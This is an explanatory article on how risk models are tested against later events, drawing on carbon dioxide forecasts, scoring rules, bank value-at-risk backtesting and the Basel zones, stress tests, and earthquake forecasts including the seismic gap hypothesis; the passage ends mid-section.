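# How risk models are tested against later events, and how to choose between rival theories of risk

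## What does it mean to test a risk estimate against events?

A risk estimate puts a number on a possible harm, such as the chance that a patient dies within a month of a heart attack or the number of large earthquakes a region should expect in five years. Doctors, banks, engineers and governments act on such numbers, and in some fields people have compared them with later events for decades. This comparison is a central part of validation, which means checking whether a model is reliable enough for a stated use. It is difficult mainly because many estimates are probabilities, which nobody can observe directly.

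A risk model is a procedure that yields a probability, frequency or size for a specified harm. A risk theory is a general account of why a kind of harm occurs, and people can build several risk models from it. The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, supplies an example of both. Each winter its scientists forecast how much the concentration of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii with an observatory on it, will rise over the coming year. (The rise is a cause of harm and not a disaster in itself, but the logic of testing is the same.) The theory behind the forecast concerns El Niño, the recurrent warming of the equatorial Pacific. Hot, dry weather in the tropics during El Niño years weakens the uptake of carbon on land, so more of the gas that people emit stays in the air. The model is an equation. For the rise between 2015 and 2016, Betts, Jones and colleagues (2018),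 in *A successful prediction of the record CO2 rise*, report that they used

rise = −0.132 + 0.415 × N + 0.237 × E

where the rise is in parts per million (ppm), N is the departure of Pacific sea temperature from its long-run average in degrees Celsius, and E is the previous year's emissions in billions of tonnes of carbon. The three coefficients come from the record of 1959 to 2014.

The equation has no term for plants, so it could keep forecasting well even if the theory were wrong and some other process linked sea temperature to carbon dioxide. It could also fail because of bad coefficients, even if the theory were right. To test the theory itself, Betts and colleagues separately simulated the land surface, and the results supported the view that El Niño had weakened the tropical carbon sink.

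### Why one outcome seldom settles the matter

Betts and colleagues forecast that atmospheric carbon dioxide would rise by 3.15 ppm in 2016, give or take 0.53, and the measured rise was 3.39 ppm. They had stated beforehand that a result inside the range would count as a success, and that the forecast would not apply if there was a major volcanic eruption. They also had a null model, which is a simple rival, such as a constant rate, that a theory must outperform for the test to support it. In their null model, emissions and ordinary variation unrelated to El Niño could account for a rise of up to about 2.7 ppm, well below the measured figure.

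A miss would have been only weak evidence against the forecast. Because the range covered two standard deviations either side of the central figure, even a good forecast would miss in about 4.5% of years. If errors in different years are independent and follow the normal (bell-shaped) curve, the chance of at least one miss is about 21% over five years, 37% over ten, and roughly even over fifteen. A forecaster who never missed over a very long series would have drawn the ranges too wide.

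*Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2026*, by Betts, Jones and colleagues, lists all ten results in the series so far. Two fell outside the forecast range. The rise was 2.57 ppm in 2023, against a forecast of 1.97 ± 0.52, and 3.58 ppm in 2024, against 2.84 ± 0.54. If the forecasts are good and their errors independent, the chance of two or more misses in ten is about 7%, which is only weak grounds for suspicion. The suspicion is slightly stronger because both misses and the 2025 result were above the central estimate, as one would expect if something outside the equation had begun to weaken carbon uptake. *Mauna Loa carbon dioxide forecast for 2025*, also by Betts, Jones and colleagues, suggests the widespread fires of 2024 as a possible cause, since some were in places such as Canada that El Niño does not normally affect. The El Niño term brought every forecast up to 2022 closer to the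 outcome than emissions alone would have done, but it moved the 2023 and 2025 forecasts in the wrong direction.

This difficulty is more acute in medicine. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)* (Riley, Archer and colleagues, 2024) notes that nobody can observe an individual patient's probability of an event, only whether the event happened. If a patient dies after a model gave them a 10% chance of death, the estimate may still have been correct, since one in ten such patients would be expected to die.

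A tester should test a set of comparable forecasts and choose the set before the outcomes are known. Someone who chooses afterwards can pick the warnings that came true or excuse each miss as a special case. Even a tester who chooses honestly needs rules for unusual years. In 2020 the Met Office updated its forecast after the pandemic cut emissions, which left two forecasts for one outcome. Both were right. If only one had been right, the record would have depended on which one the rules counted.

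### Grading a set of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so that events given a 10% chance happen about one time in ten. Discrimination is the ability to rank risky cases above safe ones. A forecaster can have either without the other. Riley and colleagues use the example of a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack, based on data from 2,188 patients, 135 of whom died. A doctor who gave every patient a 6% chance of death would be well calibrated over the group, but the estimates would not help decide whom to watch most closely. A doctor who gave 60% to everyone who later died and 50% to everyone else would rank the patients perfectly, but would greatly overstate the risk for the large majority who survived.

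A single grade that responds to both qualities is convenient. Meteorologists had been arguing about how to grade forecasts for more than half a century when Brier, at the US Weather Bureau, took up the question in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is (p − outcome)², where p is the stated probability and the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) treat both scores as losses, so lower is better.

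Suppose two forecasters, one cautious and one bold, each state the chance that five rivers will flood this spring. Rivers 1 and 4 flood.

| River | Outcome | Cautious: p | Brier | Log | Bold: p | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.95 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.105 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.160 | 0.511 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
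| 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.903 | 2.996 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.693 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.051 |
| Mean | | | 0.196 | 0.584 | | 0.184 | 0.651 |

The bold forecaster does better on the Brier score but worse on the logarithmic one. The rankings differ only because of River 4, which flooded after the bold forecaster had given it a 5% chance. A Brier loss cannot exceed 1, whereas a logarithmic loss grows without limit as the stated probability of the actual outcome approaches zero. This difference matters most for rare disasters. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), public forecasting sites also differ in their choice of score, with Good Judgment Open using the Brier score and Metaculus the logarithmic score.

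Both are proper scoring rules: a forecaster expects the best score by stating what he or she believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2004), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that such rules encourage careful and honest forecasts. Some plausible rules lack this property. Suppose a forecaster believes that a flood has a 30% chance, and her penalty is the absolute difference between the probability she states and the outcome, counted as 1 for a flood and 0 for none. If she states 30%, her expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If she states 0%, it is only 0.30, so she does better by hiding her belief. Under the Brier score, her expected penalty is lower if she states 30% (0.21) than if she states 0% (0.30).

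Scores rank forecasters. To say how far the evidence should change anyone's mind takes a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed events are under one hypothesis than under another. Treat each forecaster's numbers as a hypothesis about the rivers, and assume that the rivers flood independently. Under the cautious numbers, the chance of exactly this pattern of floods is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.054. Under the bold numbers it is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.95, or about 0.039. The ratio is 1.4 in favour of the cautious numbers. (It is also the exponential of the gap between the two total logarithmic scores, so the two methods always agree on the order.)

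A reader updates by multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which here is about 1.4 in favour of the cautious numbers. If the reader at first thought the bold numbers twice as likely to be right, the odds on the cautious numbers rise from 1:2 to 1.4:2, and their probability rises from 33% to 41%. River 4 alone favoured the cautious numbers by a factor of 10, and the other four rivers together favoured the bold numbers by a factor of about 7, so a single outcome can shift the odds a lot without refuting either set. Five events are too few to settle the matter. If further batches of five kept favouring the cautious numbers equally strongly, it would take about fourteen batches, or seventy rivers, to bring the ratio to 100. The calculation also compares only the hypotheses that someone has put forward, and both sets of numbers may be poor.

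### Forecasting ahead and replaying the past

How much trust a score deserves depends on what the forecaster knew. A prospective test uses events that happen after the forecast and scoring rules are final. A retrospective test uses events that had already happened when someone designed the model or the test. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (Zhang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) calls prospective tests the gold standard because knowledge of the outcomes cannot bias the forecast. Retrospective tests leave room for overfitting, in which a model fits chance patterns in past data so closely that its forecasts of new data get worse.

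Seismologists have taken this kind of testing further than most. *Assessment of Point Process Models for Earthquake Forecasting* (2013) describes a Californian project in which scientists fitted rival models to the same standard catalogue of past earthquakes, then submitted the number of earthquakes they expected in each of many bins of place, time and magnitude. Testing such forecasts means waiting for new earthquakes. A similar experiment in Italy began on 1 August 2009 with eighteen five-year forecasts. *Retrospective Evaluation of the Five-Year and Ten-Year CSEP-Italy Earthquake Forecasts* (2010) reports how they did in an interim test on older Italian earthquakes, which was meant to single out models that failed consistently, with the caveat that old records may be of lower quality than new ones.

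A pseudo-prospective test forecasts past events using only data from before they happened. *Forecasting the rates of future aftershocks of all generations is essential* (2019) reports one such experiment. The researchers built their models on earthquakes up to the end of 1998, forecast the years 1999 to 2003, and compared the forecasts with the record. They repeated this one year later each time, ending with 2012 to 2016. This gave them fourteen five-year tests without having to wait for new earthquakes, but neighbouring windows share four of their five years, so the tests are far from independent. Hiding the later data from the models also doesn't remove the researchers' own knowledge of the test period, which may influence their choice of method. Zhang and colleagues warn that tests on past data can break the rule against using later information in subtle ways.

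### Can anyone verify a model of nature?

Even passing a clean prospective test does not prove a model true. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a numerical model of a natural system, in the sense of proving it true. Proof is possible in closed systems such as arithmetic, where people define every symbol. A groundwater model is open because its builders have incomplete measurements of the rock, average away its fine structure, and have to assume that whatever they left out does not matter.

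If the model's forecast fails, the central idea may be wrong, or one of the added assumptions may be, and often there is no simple way to tell which. If the forecast succeeds, concluding that the model is true would be the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Oreskes and colleagues give the example of a scientist who says that if it rains, she will stay at home and revise a paper. A visitor who finds her at home revising cannot infer that it is raining. Similarly, several different models may produce the same output, and two errors in a model may cancel each other out.

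Betts and colleagues later found two mistakes in their carbon dioxide forecast for 2016 that partly cancelled each other. They had misread the emissions figure, which made the predicted rise 0.13 ppm too small, and a drafting error then made the predicted concentration about 0.41 ppm too high. The published concentration of 404.45 ppm was still within the stated margin of the 404.28 ppm that the observatory measured, so the result alone gave readers no reason to suspect either mistake.

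On this view, successful comparisons can confirm a model by degrees, and more strongly as they grow in number and variety, but they can never prove it. Oreskes and colleagues also had practical reasons for caution. In a review of five studies that checked old groundwater forecasts against what later happened, no model had predicted the future accurately, though such models often match past data well. Oreskes and colleagues concluded that models are mainly valuable as heuristics, which guide further study and challenge existing ideas.

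Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, granted that no comparison with data can prove that a model's scientific content is true. He used "validation" to mean that users state what the model is for, how well it must perform and under what conditions, and then check whether it does. A model that passes is acceptable for that use, even though its mechanism may be wrong, and it needs a new test if conditions change. This seems right as far as it goes, and banks and hospitals validate models in the same sense. But Oreskes and colleagues had already seen its weakness, which is that whoever decides what counts as adequate can relax the requirement until the model passes.

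One remedy is to set the requirement before anyone runs the model. *Towards a methodology for testing models as hypotheses in the inexact sciences* (Beven, 2019) does this for models of rainfall and river flow by deriving limits of acceptability from the errors in the observations alone. Every available model may fail these limits, but Beven thinks hydrologists learn more from rejecting a model than from accepting the best of a poor set.

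The two sides disagree less in practice than their vocabulary suggests. Oreskes later wrote, in *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*, that scientists should use short-range output to evaluate models, and her objection was to long-range deterministic predictions. The two sides would have little to disagree about over a yearly carbon dioxide forecast. The difficulty arises with uses such as showing that a nuclear waste store will stay safe in the long term, because the decision has to be made well before the outcomes that would test the model.

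## How are risk models checked when outcomes arrive daily?

A bank that trades shares, bonds and currencies learns by the end of the next day how its risk forecast turned out. Large banks usually state the forecast as value at risk, a loss that they should rarely exceed. If a bank reports a one-day value at risk of $10 million at the common 1% level, it should lose more than $10 million on only one trading day in a hundred. A day when the loss exceeds the value at risk is called an exception.

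Many banks calculate the loss limit by historical simulation. They work out what the positions they hold today would have gained or lost on each of the past several hundred days, rank the results, and set the limit at the loss that only the worst 1% of days exceeded. This method uses little theory beyond the assumption that tomorrow's market will resemble the days in the record. But the limits are easy to check with a backtest, which compares a model's stated loss limits with the losses recorded over a past period. If the bank uses the limits it issued at the time, each one is a forecast made before the outcome, and there are about 250 such forecasts in a year of trading days.

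### Counting exceptions

Since the late 1990s, supervisors have let banks use their own models to calculate part of their required capital, the money a bank must have available to absorb losses. A lower value at risk means less required capital, so banks have a motive to understate the risk. To check for this, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, published its *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* in 1996. Under the framework, supervisors count the exceptions in the most recent 250 trading days, and a correct model would give 2.5 on average.

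Four or fewer exceptions put the bank in the green zone, and the supervisor does nothing. Five to nine put it in the yellow zone, where the supervisor normally raises the capital requirement unless the bank can show its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes the model is faulty. Under the 1996 rules, the capital requirement was at least three times the bank's average value at risk. The multiplier rose to 3.4 at five exceptions, 3.85 at nine and 4 in the red zone.

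The zone boundaries come from the binomial distribution. If every day has the same probability p of an exception, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k exceptions in 250 days is

P(k) = C(250, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the terms for zero to four exceptions gives the chance of a green result.

| True exception rate | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
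|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (correct model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

The count usually catches terrible models but often misses mediocre ones. A bank whose losses exceed the limit twice as often as they should still has a 44% chance of a green year. A green year is only about twice as likely under a correct model as under one with a 2% rate, so a supervisor who initially thought the two equally likely should be 67% confident after a green year that the model is correct. The difference matters for capital because, if daily results followed the normal curve, a limit that covers 98% of days would have to rise by about 14% to cover 99%. The increase would be larger if the distribution had a heavy tail, with a few extreme losses accounting for much of the total.

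The Basle Committee acknowledged this weakness. No single cut-off keeps both kinds of error rare, so the Committee created a middle zone in which the bank bears the burden of proof. A longer record would help. A supervisor who rejected every model with six or more exceptions in 250 days would reject about 4% of correct models and 38% of models with a 2% exception rate. With a cut-off of sixteen exceptions in 1,000 days, the supervisor would reject just under 5% of correct models and about 85% of those with a 2% rate. But the bank could then have held too little capital for four years, and by the end it might be trading different products with a different model.

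The testers also have to decide what counts as a loss. A bank calculates value at risk for the positions it holds at the close of business, but its actual result the next day includes new trades and customer fees. Fees are usually positive, so they can hide exceptions. The new trades can create exceptions unrelated to the quality of the calculation. In 1996 the Committee urged banks to test against both the actual result and a hypothetical one in which the positions stay fixed. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*, the current text, requires both tests and uses the higher count of exceptions. The zone boundaries are the same, but the yellow zone is now called amber and the multiplier runs from 1.5 to 2.

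The number of exceptions also doesn't explain why they happened. The 1996 framework lists causes that include an overseas office misreporting its positions, a computer dividing by 250 instead of 225, bad luck, and a market that has become more volatile than the past data implied. Oreskes and colleagues described the same difficulty for models of nature. Banks are better placed than people who model nature to find the cause, because they can repeat the backtest for each trading desk and see where the exceptions come from.

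### Testing the rate and the clustering

Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed a formal test of whether exceptions occur at the stated rate. With x exceptions in T days, an observed rate r = x/T and a claimed rate p, the test statistic is

LR = 2 × ln[ (r/p)^x × ((1 − r)/(1 − p))^(T − x) ]

The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the observed rate and the claimed one. It is zero when the two rates agree and grows as they move apart. In a long record, a correct model would produce a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, so testers usually reject a model that exceeds that figure. For a 1% limit and 250 days, four exceptions give 0.8, six give 3.6, seven give 5.5 and ten give 13, so the test rejects a model with seven or more.

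Unlike the Basel zones, Kupiec's test can reject a model for being too cautious. A year with no exceptions gives a test statistic of 5.0 (taking 0 × log 0 as 0), which is high enough to reject the model. But a correct model has an 8% chance of such a year, so over 250 days the test would reject a correct model about 9.5% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%. Berkowitz, Christoffersen and Pelletier (2007), in *Evaluating Value-at-Risk Models with Desk-Level Data*, avoid this problem by simulating what a correct model would produce in a sample of the actual size.

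Neither the Basel count nor Kupiec's test accounts for when exceptions happen. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work checked only the overall rate. If a model is right, an exception yesterday should not make one today more likely. If exceptions cluster, the bank should have raised its limit after the first one. Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, points out that a bank may also find a run of large unexpected losses harder to survive than somewhat more of them spread over the year.

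Christoffersen's test compares how often exceptions occur on the day after an exception with how often they occur on other days. Suppose a bank has four exceptions in 250 days, all on consecutive days. The bank is in the green zone, and Kupiec's statistic is only 0.8. But three of the four days after an exception were also exceptions, compared with one of the 245 days after a day without an exception. The likelihood ratio statistic for clustering is 23.5, far above the cut-off of 3.84.

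The test detects only dependence between one day and the next. If the same four exceptions fell on alternate days, the statistic would drop to about 0.1, although four exceptions in seven trading days would still worry a risk manager. Later tests therefore use the number of days between exceptions. If the model is correct, the chance of an exception doesn't depend on how long ago the last one was, but if exceptions cluster, the chance is highest just after one and then falls. Campbell reports a simulation in which this approach detected a faulty model 46% of the time, compared with 28% for Christoffersen's original test.

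Berkowitz and colleagues state more generally that nothing the risk manager knew when setting the limit should help predict whether the loss will exceed it. Many tests are therefore possible, because a tester can try any earlier information as a predictor. They compared several tests on data simulated to resemble the daily results of four trading desks at one large bank. A regression that used the previous day's exception and the current value at risk to predict exceptions performed best overall. Tests based on the gaps between exceptions also did well in many cases.

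### The banks' record before and during the crisis

Banks rarely publish their daily limits and results, but supervisors can see them. In *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) used confidential data on five large US banks. The data run through the financial crisis and, for four of the banks, begin in the early 2000s. They dated the start of the crisis to June 2007, when the market for mortgage securities began to collapse. To protect the banks' identities, they did not disclose when the crisis sample ends.

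| Bank | Exception rate before June 2007 | Exception rate in the crisis | p-value for next-day clustering in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | under 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 0.631 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 0.080 |
| 4 | 0.0% | 5.1% | under 0.001 |
| 5 | not reported | 2.7% | 0.002 |

(The p-value is the chance of clustering at least this strong if exceptions were really independent.)

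Before the crisis, the limits were much too high, on average roughly twice the loss that the banks exceeded on 1% of days. This was partly because the recorded results included fees, which made losses look smaller. The Basel count would not have flagged the problem, because it penalises banks only for having too many exceptions.

During the crisis every bank had far too many exceptions. At the rates in the table, a 250-day year would have about seven exceptions at Bank 5, ten at Bank 1 and twenty-five at Bank 2. But the evidence that exceptions clustered within the crisis is strong only at Banks 1, 4 and 5. It is weak at Bank 3 and absent at Bank 2, where exceptions were frequent throughout.

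Over the whole period, the exception rate at four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%, because years with almost no exceptions offset the crisis. A supervisor who applied only Kupiec's test to the full record would have passed those four models. The clustering tests rejected all five, since nearly every exception fell in the crisis. The limits were too high when markets were calm and too low during the crisis.

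The limits took months to catch up with the sudden volatility in trading results because of how the banks calculated them. Three of the five banks used standard historical simulation, and the records behind the banks' limits covered one to five years, with an average of about three. With three years of data, or about 750 days, the 1% limit is close to the eighth-worst result. Each new very bad day moves the limit up by only one place in the ranking, so it takes around eight such days before the limit reflects the new conditions alone. The banks also added new market data about a month late on average.

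O'Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' models with simpler rivals that used nothing but each bank's own past profits and losses. One was a GARCH model, in which the forecast of tomorrow's variance is

variance tomorrow = b₀ + b₁ × variance today + b₂ × (today's surprise)²

where the surprise is the gap between the day's result and the expected one. A single bad day raises the next day's limit at once. In the crisis this model had fewer exceptions than the banks' own models, though still too many, and showed little sign of clustering. It did so without any knowledge of what the banks were holding.

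If a simple model beats an elaborate one on both tests, that is strong evidence against the elaborate one, at least for setting a total limit. But the simple model overreacted to single large losses, and at most of the banks its limits were slightly less correlated than the bank's own limits with the size of the next day's gain or loss. It also did not show which positions were dangerous, which a risk manager needs to know. So the choice between the two depended on the use, as Rykiel argued for ecological models.

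The banks and their supervisors had some warning. An earlier study by Berkowitz and O'Brien, cited by O'Brien and Szerszen, looked at six large US banks from 1998 to 2000. It found that limits were too high in general and that exceptions clustered after Russia defaulted on its debt in August 1998. The 1996 framework had already noted that a sudden change in market behaviour could produce many exceptions with a single cause, and that this could happen with any value-at-risk model because all of them rely on past markets.

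### Losses beyond the limit

An exception counts the same whether the loss exceeds the limit by one dollar or by a billion. Bank 2's worst exception during the crisis exceeded that day's limit by about 38 times the bank's average limit for the period. Expected shortfall, the mean loss on the worst 1% of days, is meant to capture such losses. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* now requires banks to calculate expected shortfall for their capital requirements, but it still sets the zones by counting exceptions to a 99% limit.

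Expected shortfall, the average loss over a desk's worst days, is harder to grade than value at risk. Value at risk has scoring functions that give honest forecasts the best expected score, as proper scoring rules do for probabilities. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, showed that expected shortfall has none. Suppose that in a calm market a trading desk loses $20 million on one day in 200 and breaks even on the rest, so its average loss over the worst 1% of days is $10 million. In a choppy market it loses $10 million on one day in ten and breaks even otherwise, so the average is again $10 million. A suitable scoring function would have to give a forecast of $10 million the best expected score in each market, and therefore also when each day is equally likely to be calm or choppy. But in that case the average loss over the worst 1% of days is $12.5 million.

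Now suppose the forecaster thinks the two markets are equally likely tomorrow. The expected penalty for any forecast is the average of its expected penalties in the two markets. Since $10 million has the lowest expected penalty in both, it also has the lowest average. But the true expected shortfall is now $12.5 million, because the worst 1% of days consists of 0.25% with a loss of $20 million and 0.75% with a loss of $10 million. The wrong forecast therefore has the lowest expected penalty, so no penalty function can always favor the true expected shortfall.

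Fissler and Ziegel (2016), in *Higher Order Elicitability and Osband's Principle*, found a way round this, which is to score the two forecasts together. Let v be the stated value at risk, e the stated expected shortfall, and x the amount by which the day's loss exceeds v, or zero if it does not. One score of this kind, where lower is better, is

score = (v + 100x)/e + ln(e)

Raising v by a dollar adds one dollar to the bracket every day and subtracts 100 dollars on each day when the loss exceeds v. These changes balance when the loss exceeds v on exactly 1% of days, so the average of the bracket is lowest when v is the true value at risk. That lowest average equals the true expected shortfall, ES. The average score is then ES/e + ln(e), which is lowest when e equals ES. The forecaster therefore gets the lowest average score by reporting both figures truthfully.

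Suppose a bank states a daily limit of $10 million for 1,000 days and has ten exceptions, with an average loss of $15 million on those days. In millions, the bracket averages 10 + 100 × 50/1,000 = 15. A stated shortfall of $15 million then gets a mean score of 3.71, compared with 3.73 for $12 million and 3.75 for $20 million. This ranking is correct, but it depends on ten of the 1,000 days. Any score for the tail is limited in this way because extreme losses are rare.

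O'Brien and Szerszen's findings from the financial crisis support this caution. They estimated expected shortfall from the banks' past results with several versions of the GARCH model. The estimates were fairly close to one another before the crisis but diverged during it, most of all for the two banks with the most extreme losses. In the one version they examined more closely, the estimates were much smaller than the actual losses on days with an exception in the crisis. Expected shortfall is a more useful measure than value at risk, but a bank needs more data to estimate it equally well, and such data are scarcest when the bank most needs the estimate.

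### A stress test that failed

Another way to deal with rare losses is to choose a bad scenario and calculate what it would cost, which is called a stress test. Two companies, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, bought and guaranteed a large share of American home loans. Before the crisis, their US regulator used a stress test to decide how much capital they needed to survive ten bad years. The test did not reveal how exposed they were, and the government took control of both in September 2008.

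*The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) identified two faults, each of which led to a large underestimate of mortgage losses. The regulator left the model's equations and coefficients unchanged for as long as the rule was in force, while the mortgage market changed. The assumed fall in house prices was also too mild.

The two faults call for different checks. A stress test forecasts the losses that would follow if house prices took a certain path. If prices take a worse path, the scenario was wrong, but the forecast may still be correct for the path it assumed. A tester can separate the two faults by putting the actual house prices into the model and comparing the losses it predicts with those that occurred. The regulator could have done this every year, long before the crash, because borrowers miss payments in good times too. Frame and colleagues criticize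 this kind of neglect in their finding about the frozen coefficients. Checking the scenario is much harder, because nationwide crashes in house prices are rare and a decade without one gives little evidence of how bad the next will be.

### What US supervisors now ask for

Banks use models for much more than trading limits, and most of these uses have no fixed count of exceptions. From 2011, the main American guidance on checking models was a letter known as SR 11-7. The Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) names three parts of validation: conceptual soundness, outcomes analysis and continued monitoring.

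Outcomes analysis compares a model's output with what happened, taking the model's purpose into account. It can be a backtest or a study of outliers, depending on the model and the data. If the errors are material or stay outside the bank's thresholds, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgement, the guidance recommends comparing its output quantitatively with outcomes to assess that judgement.

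To check conceptual soundness, a bank examines and documents the model's design, including its assumptions, data and underlying judgements, and how its developers built and tested it. The guidance says that evaluating the theory of why losses occur may be important for some models, but that for others it may be more practical to measure how interpretable the model is or to compare it with other models. A bank could therefore judge a model sound without a convincing account of why it works.

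The guidance is also much less strict than the Basel backtest. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two regulators, repeats that good practice at one bank may be unsuitable at another. That is reasonable for models that differ as much as a credit score and a trading limit. But a bank that sets its own thresholds can set them loosely, as Oreskes and colleagues feared. The Basel Committee, by contrast, decided what ten exceptions would mean before any bank had reported one under its rules.

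## Can forecasts published in advance decide between rival theories?

A bank can learn from a backtest that its loss limits are too low without learning why markets crash. Seismologists have come closer to testing theories as well as models, because they disagree about how a large earthquake affects the chance of another. According to the seismic gap theory, a large earthquake releases the stress on its stretch of fault, and another is unlikely until the stress has built up again. The most dangerous stretches, called gaps, are therefore those that have been quiet longest. Other seismologists think that large earthquakes cluster, so more are likely where there has been recent activity. In the natural null model, which lies between these two views, each place has its own constant earthquake rate, regardless of the time since the last one.

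The gap theory is intuitive because tectonic plates move past each other at a steady rate over geological time, so a stretch of fault that has fallen behind should eventually catch up. But a test at one place provides little evidence. Jackson's *Hypothesis testing and earthquake prediction* describes a forecast that gave a 95% chance of an earthquake at Parkfield, California, between 1983 and 1993, but none occurred. If earthquakes at Parkfield happen at random about once in 22 years, a quiet decade has a probability of 63%, compared with 5% under the forecast, so the failure favoured the random model by about 13 to 1. A success would have favoured the forecast by only 2.6 to 1. Most of the scientists involved changed the forecast's parameters and kept the theory.

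### The 1979 forecast

The result of a test on many places at once is harder to explain away. In 1979 McCann and three colleagues, among them Nishenko and Sykes, divided the plate boundaries around the Pacific into 125 zones and coloured them by their potential for large earthquakes. Red marked the highest potential, orange the next highest, and green the lowest. The other 38 zones were special cases, such as places with an incomplete historical record.

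*Seismic gaps and earthquakes* (Rong, Jackson and Kagan, 2003) compared this map with the shallow earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more from June 1978 to the end of 1998. It used three lists of magnitudes, which gave slightly different earthquake counts.

| Zone colour | Forecast potential | Zones | Zones with an earthquake | Average earthquakes per zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Highest | 17 | 4 or 5 | 0.39 |
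| Orange | Second | 34 | 15 to 19 | 1.15 |
| Green | Lowest | 36 | 14 to 18 | 1.13 |

The red zones, supposedly the most dangerous, were the quietest. Judging how strongly this counts against the theory requires probabilities, but McCann's group had published only a ranking, so Rong and colleagues supplied the probabilities themselves. About 48% of the orange and green zones had an earthquake, so they used 48% as the baseline and assumed that a red zone was either 1.5 times as likely to have one (72%) or twice as likely (96%).

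The binomial formula behind the Basel zones gives the probability that five or fewer of the 17 red zones would have an earthquake. That probability is about 1 in 3,100 if each red zone had a 72% chance of an earthquake, and less than one in a trillion if each had a 96% chance. If red zones were no different from the rest, it would be about 10%. For exactly five, the likelihood ratio favours no difference over the 72% chance by about 220 to 1.

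These figures depend on the advantage the testers assumed. If a red zone were only 10% more likely than the others to have an earthquake, the chance of five or fewer would be 4.5%, which makes that version doubtful but does not rule it out. An advantage that small would be little help in deciding where to strengthen buildings.

Kagan and Jackson's *Seismic Gap Hypothesis* (1991) reported an earlier version of the test, which rejected the 1979 forecast after ten years. Nishenko and Sykes replied in 1993, and Jackson and Kagan published a rebuttal. The dispute was mainly about how to read the forecast and which earthquakes should count. Nishenko and Sykes suggested that the forecast was meant for magnitude 7.5 and above. Rong and colleagues point out that the 1979 paper clearly gave magnitude 7 as the threshold, but they also ran the test at 7.5. Only one or two red zones had an earthquake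 that large. With a baseline of 25%, the chance that two or fewer would have one was 2% if red zones were 1.5 times as likely to, and 0.1% if they were twice as likely.

Rong and colleagues also counted every earthquake in each zone. At magnitude 7, they rejected equal rates with 99.6% confidence and concluded that red zones had the lower rate. That confidence is probably too high because the test treats earthquakes as independent. If they cluster, a few busy zones can create a large difference by chance. The evidence that gaps are safer than other places is therefore weaker than the evidence that they are not much more dangerous.

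### Testing Nishenko's probabilities

Nishenko later produced a forecast that left less room for argument. For each zone he named a characteristic earthquake, the size he thought recurred there. He estimated the probability of another such earthquake in the ten years starting in January 1989, using the average interval between them and the time since the last one. The usual citation is a 1991 journal article, but he had published almost the same forecast in 1989.

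Rong and colleagues could use 98 of his zones. For the null model, they estimated a constant yearly rate r in each zone by smoothing the map of earthquakes from 1977 to 1988. The probability of at least one earthquake in t years is then

p = 1 − exp(−r × t)

They applied three tests, which Jackson had also set out in his paper.

The number test compares the number of zones that had a qualifying earthquake with the number forecast. Nishenko's probabilities add up to about 17.5 zones and the null model's to 3.3, while the actual number was five. To see how much of the difference could be due to chance, Rong and colleagues drew a random number between 0 and 1 for every zone, counted the zone as filled if the number was below the forecast probability, and repeated this 100,000 times. Almost none of the simulations based on Nishenko's probabilities had as few as five filled zones. Five was well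 within the normal range for the null model.

The likelihood test also depends on which zones had earthquakes. The tester adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the forecast gave to each zone's actual outcome, which gives the logarithmic score with its sign reversed. A forecast fails if its total is lower than 95% of the totals from records simulated with its own probabilities. Where a forecast gives a zone less than an even chance of an earthquake, it scores better if the zone stays quiet than if an earthquake happens, so a forecast of far too many earthquakes can still pass. Jackson and his co-authors therefore say that nobody should use the likelihood test without the number test.

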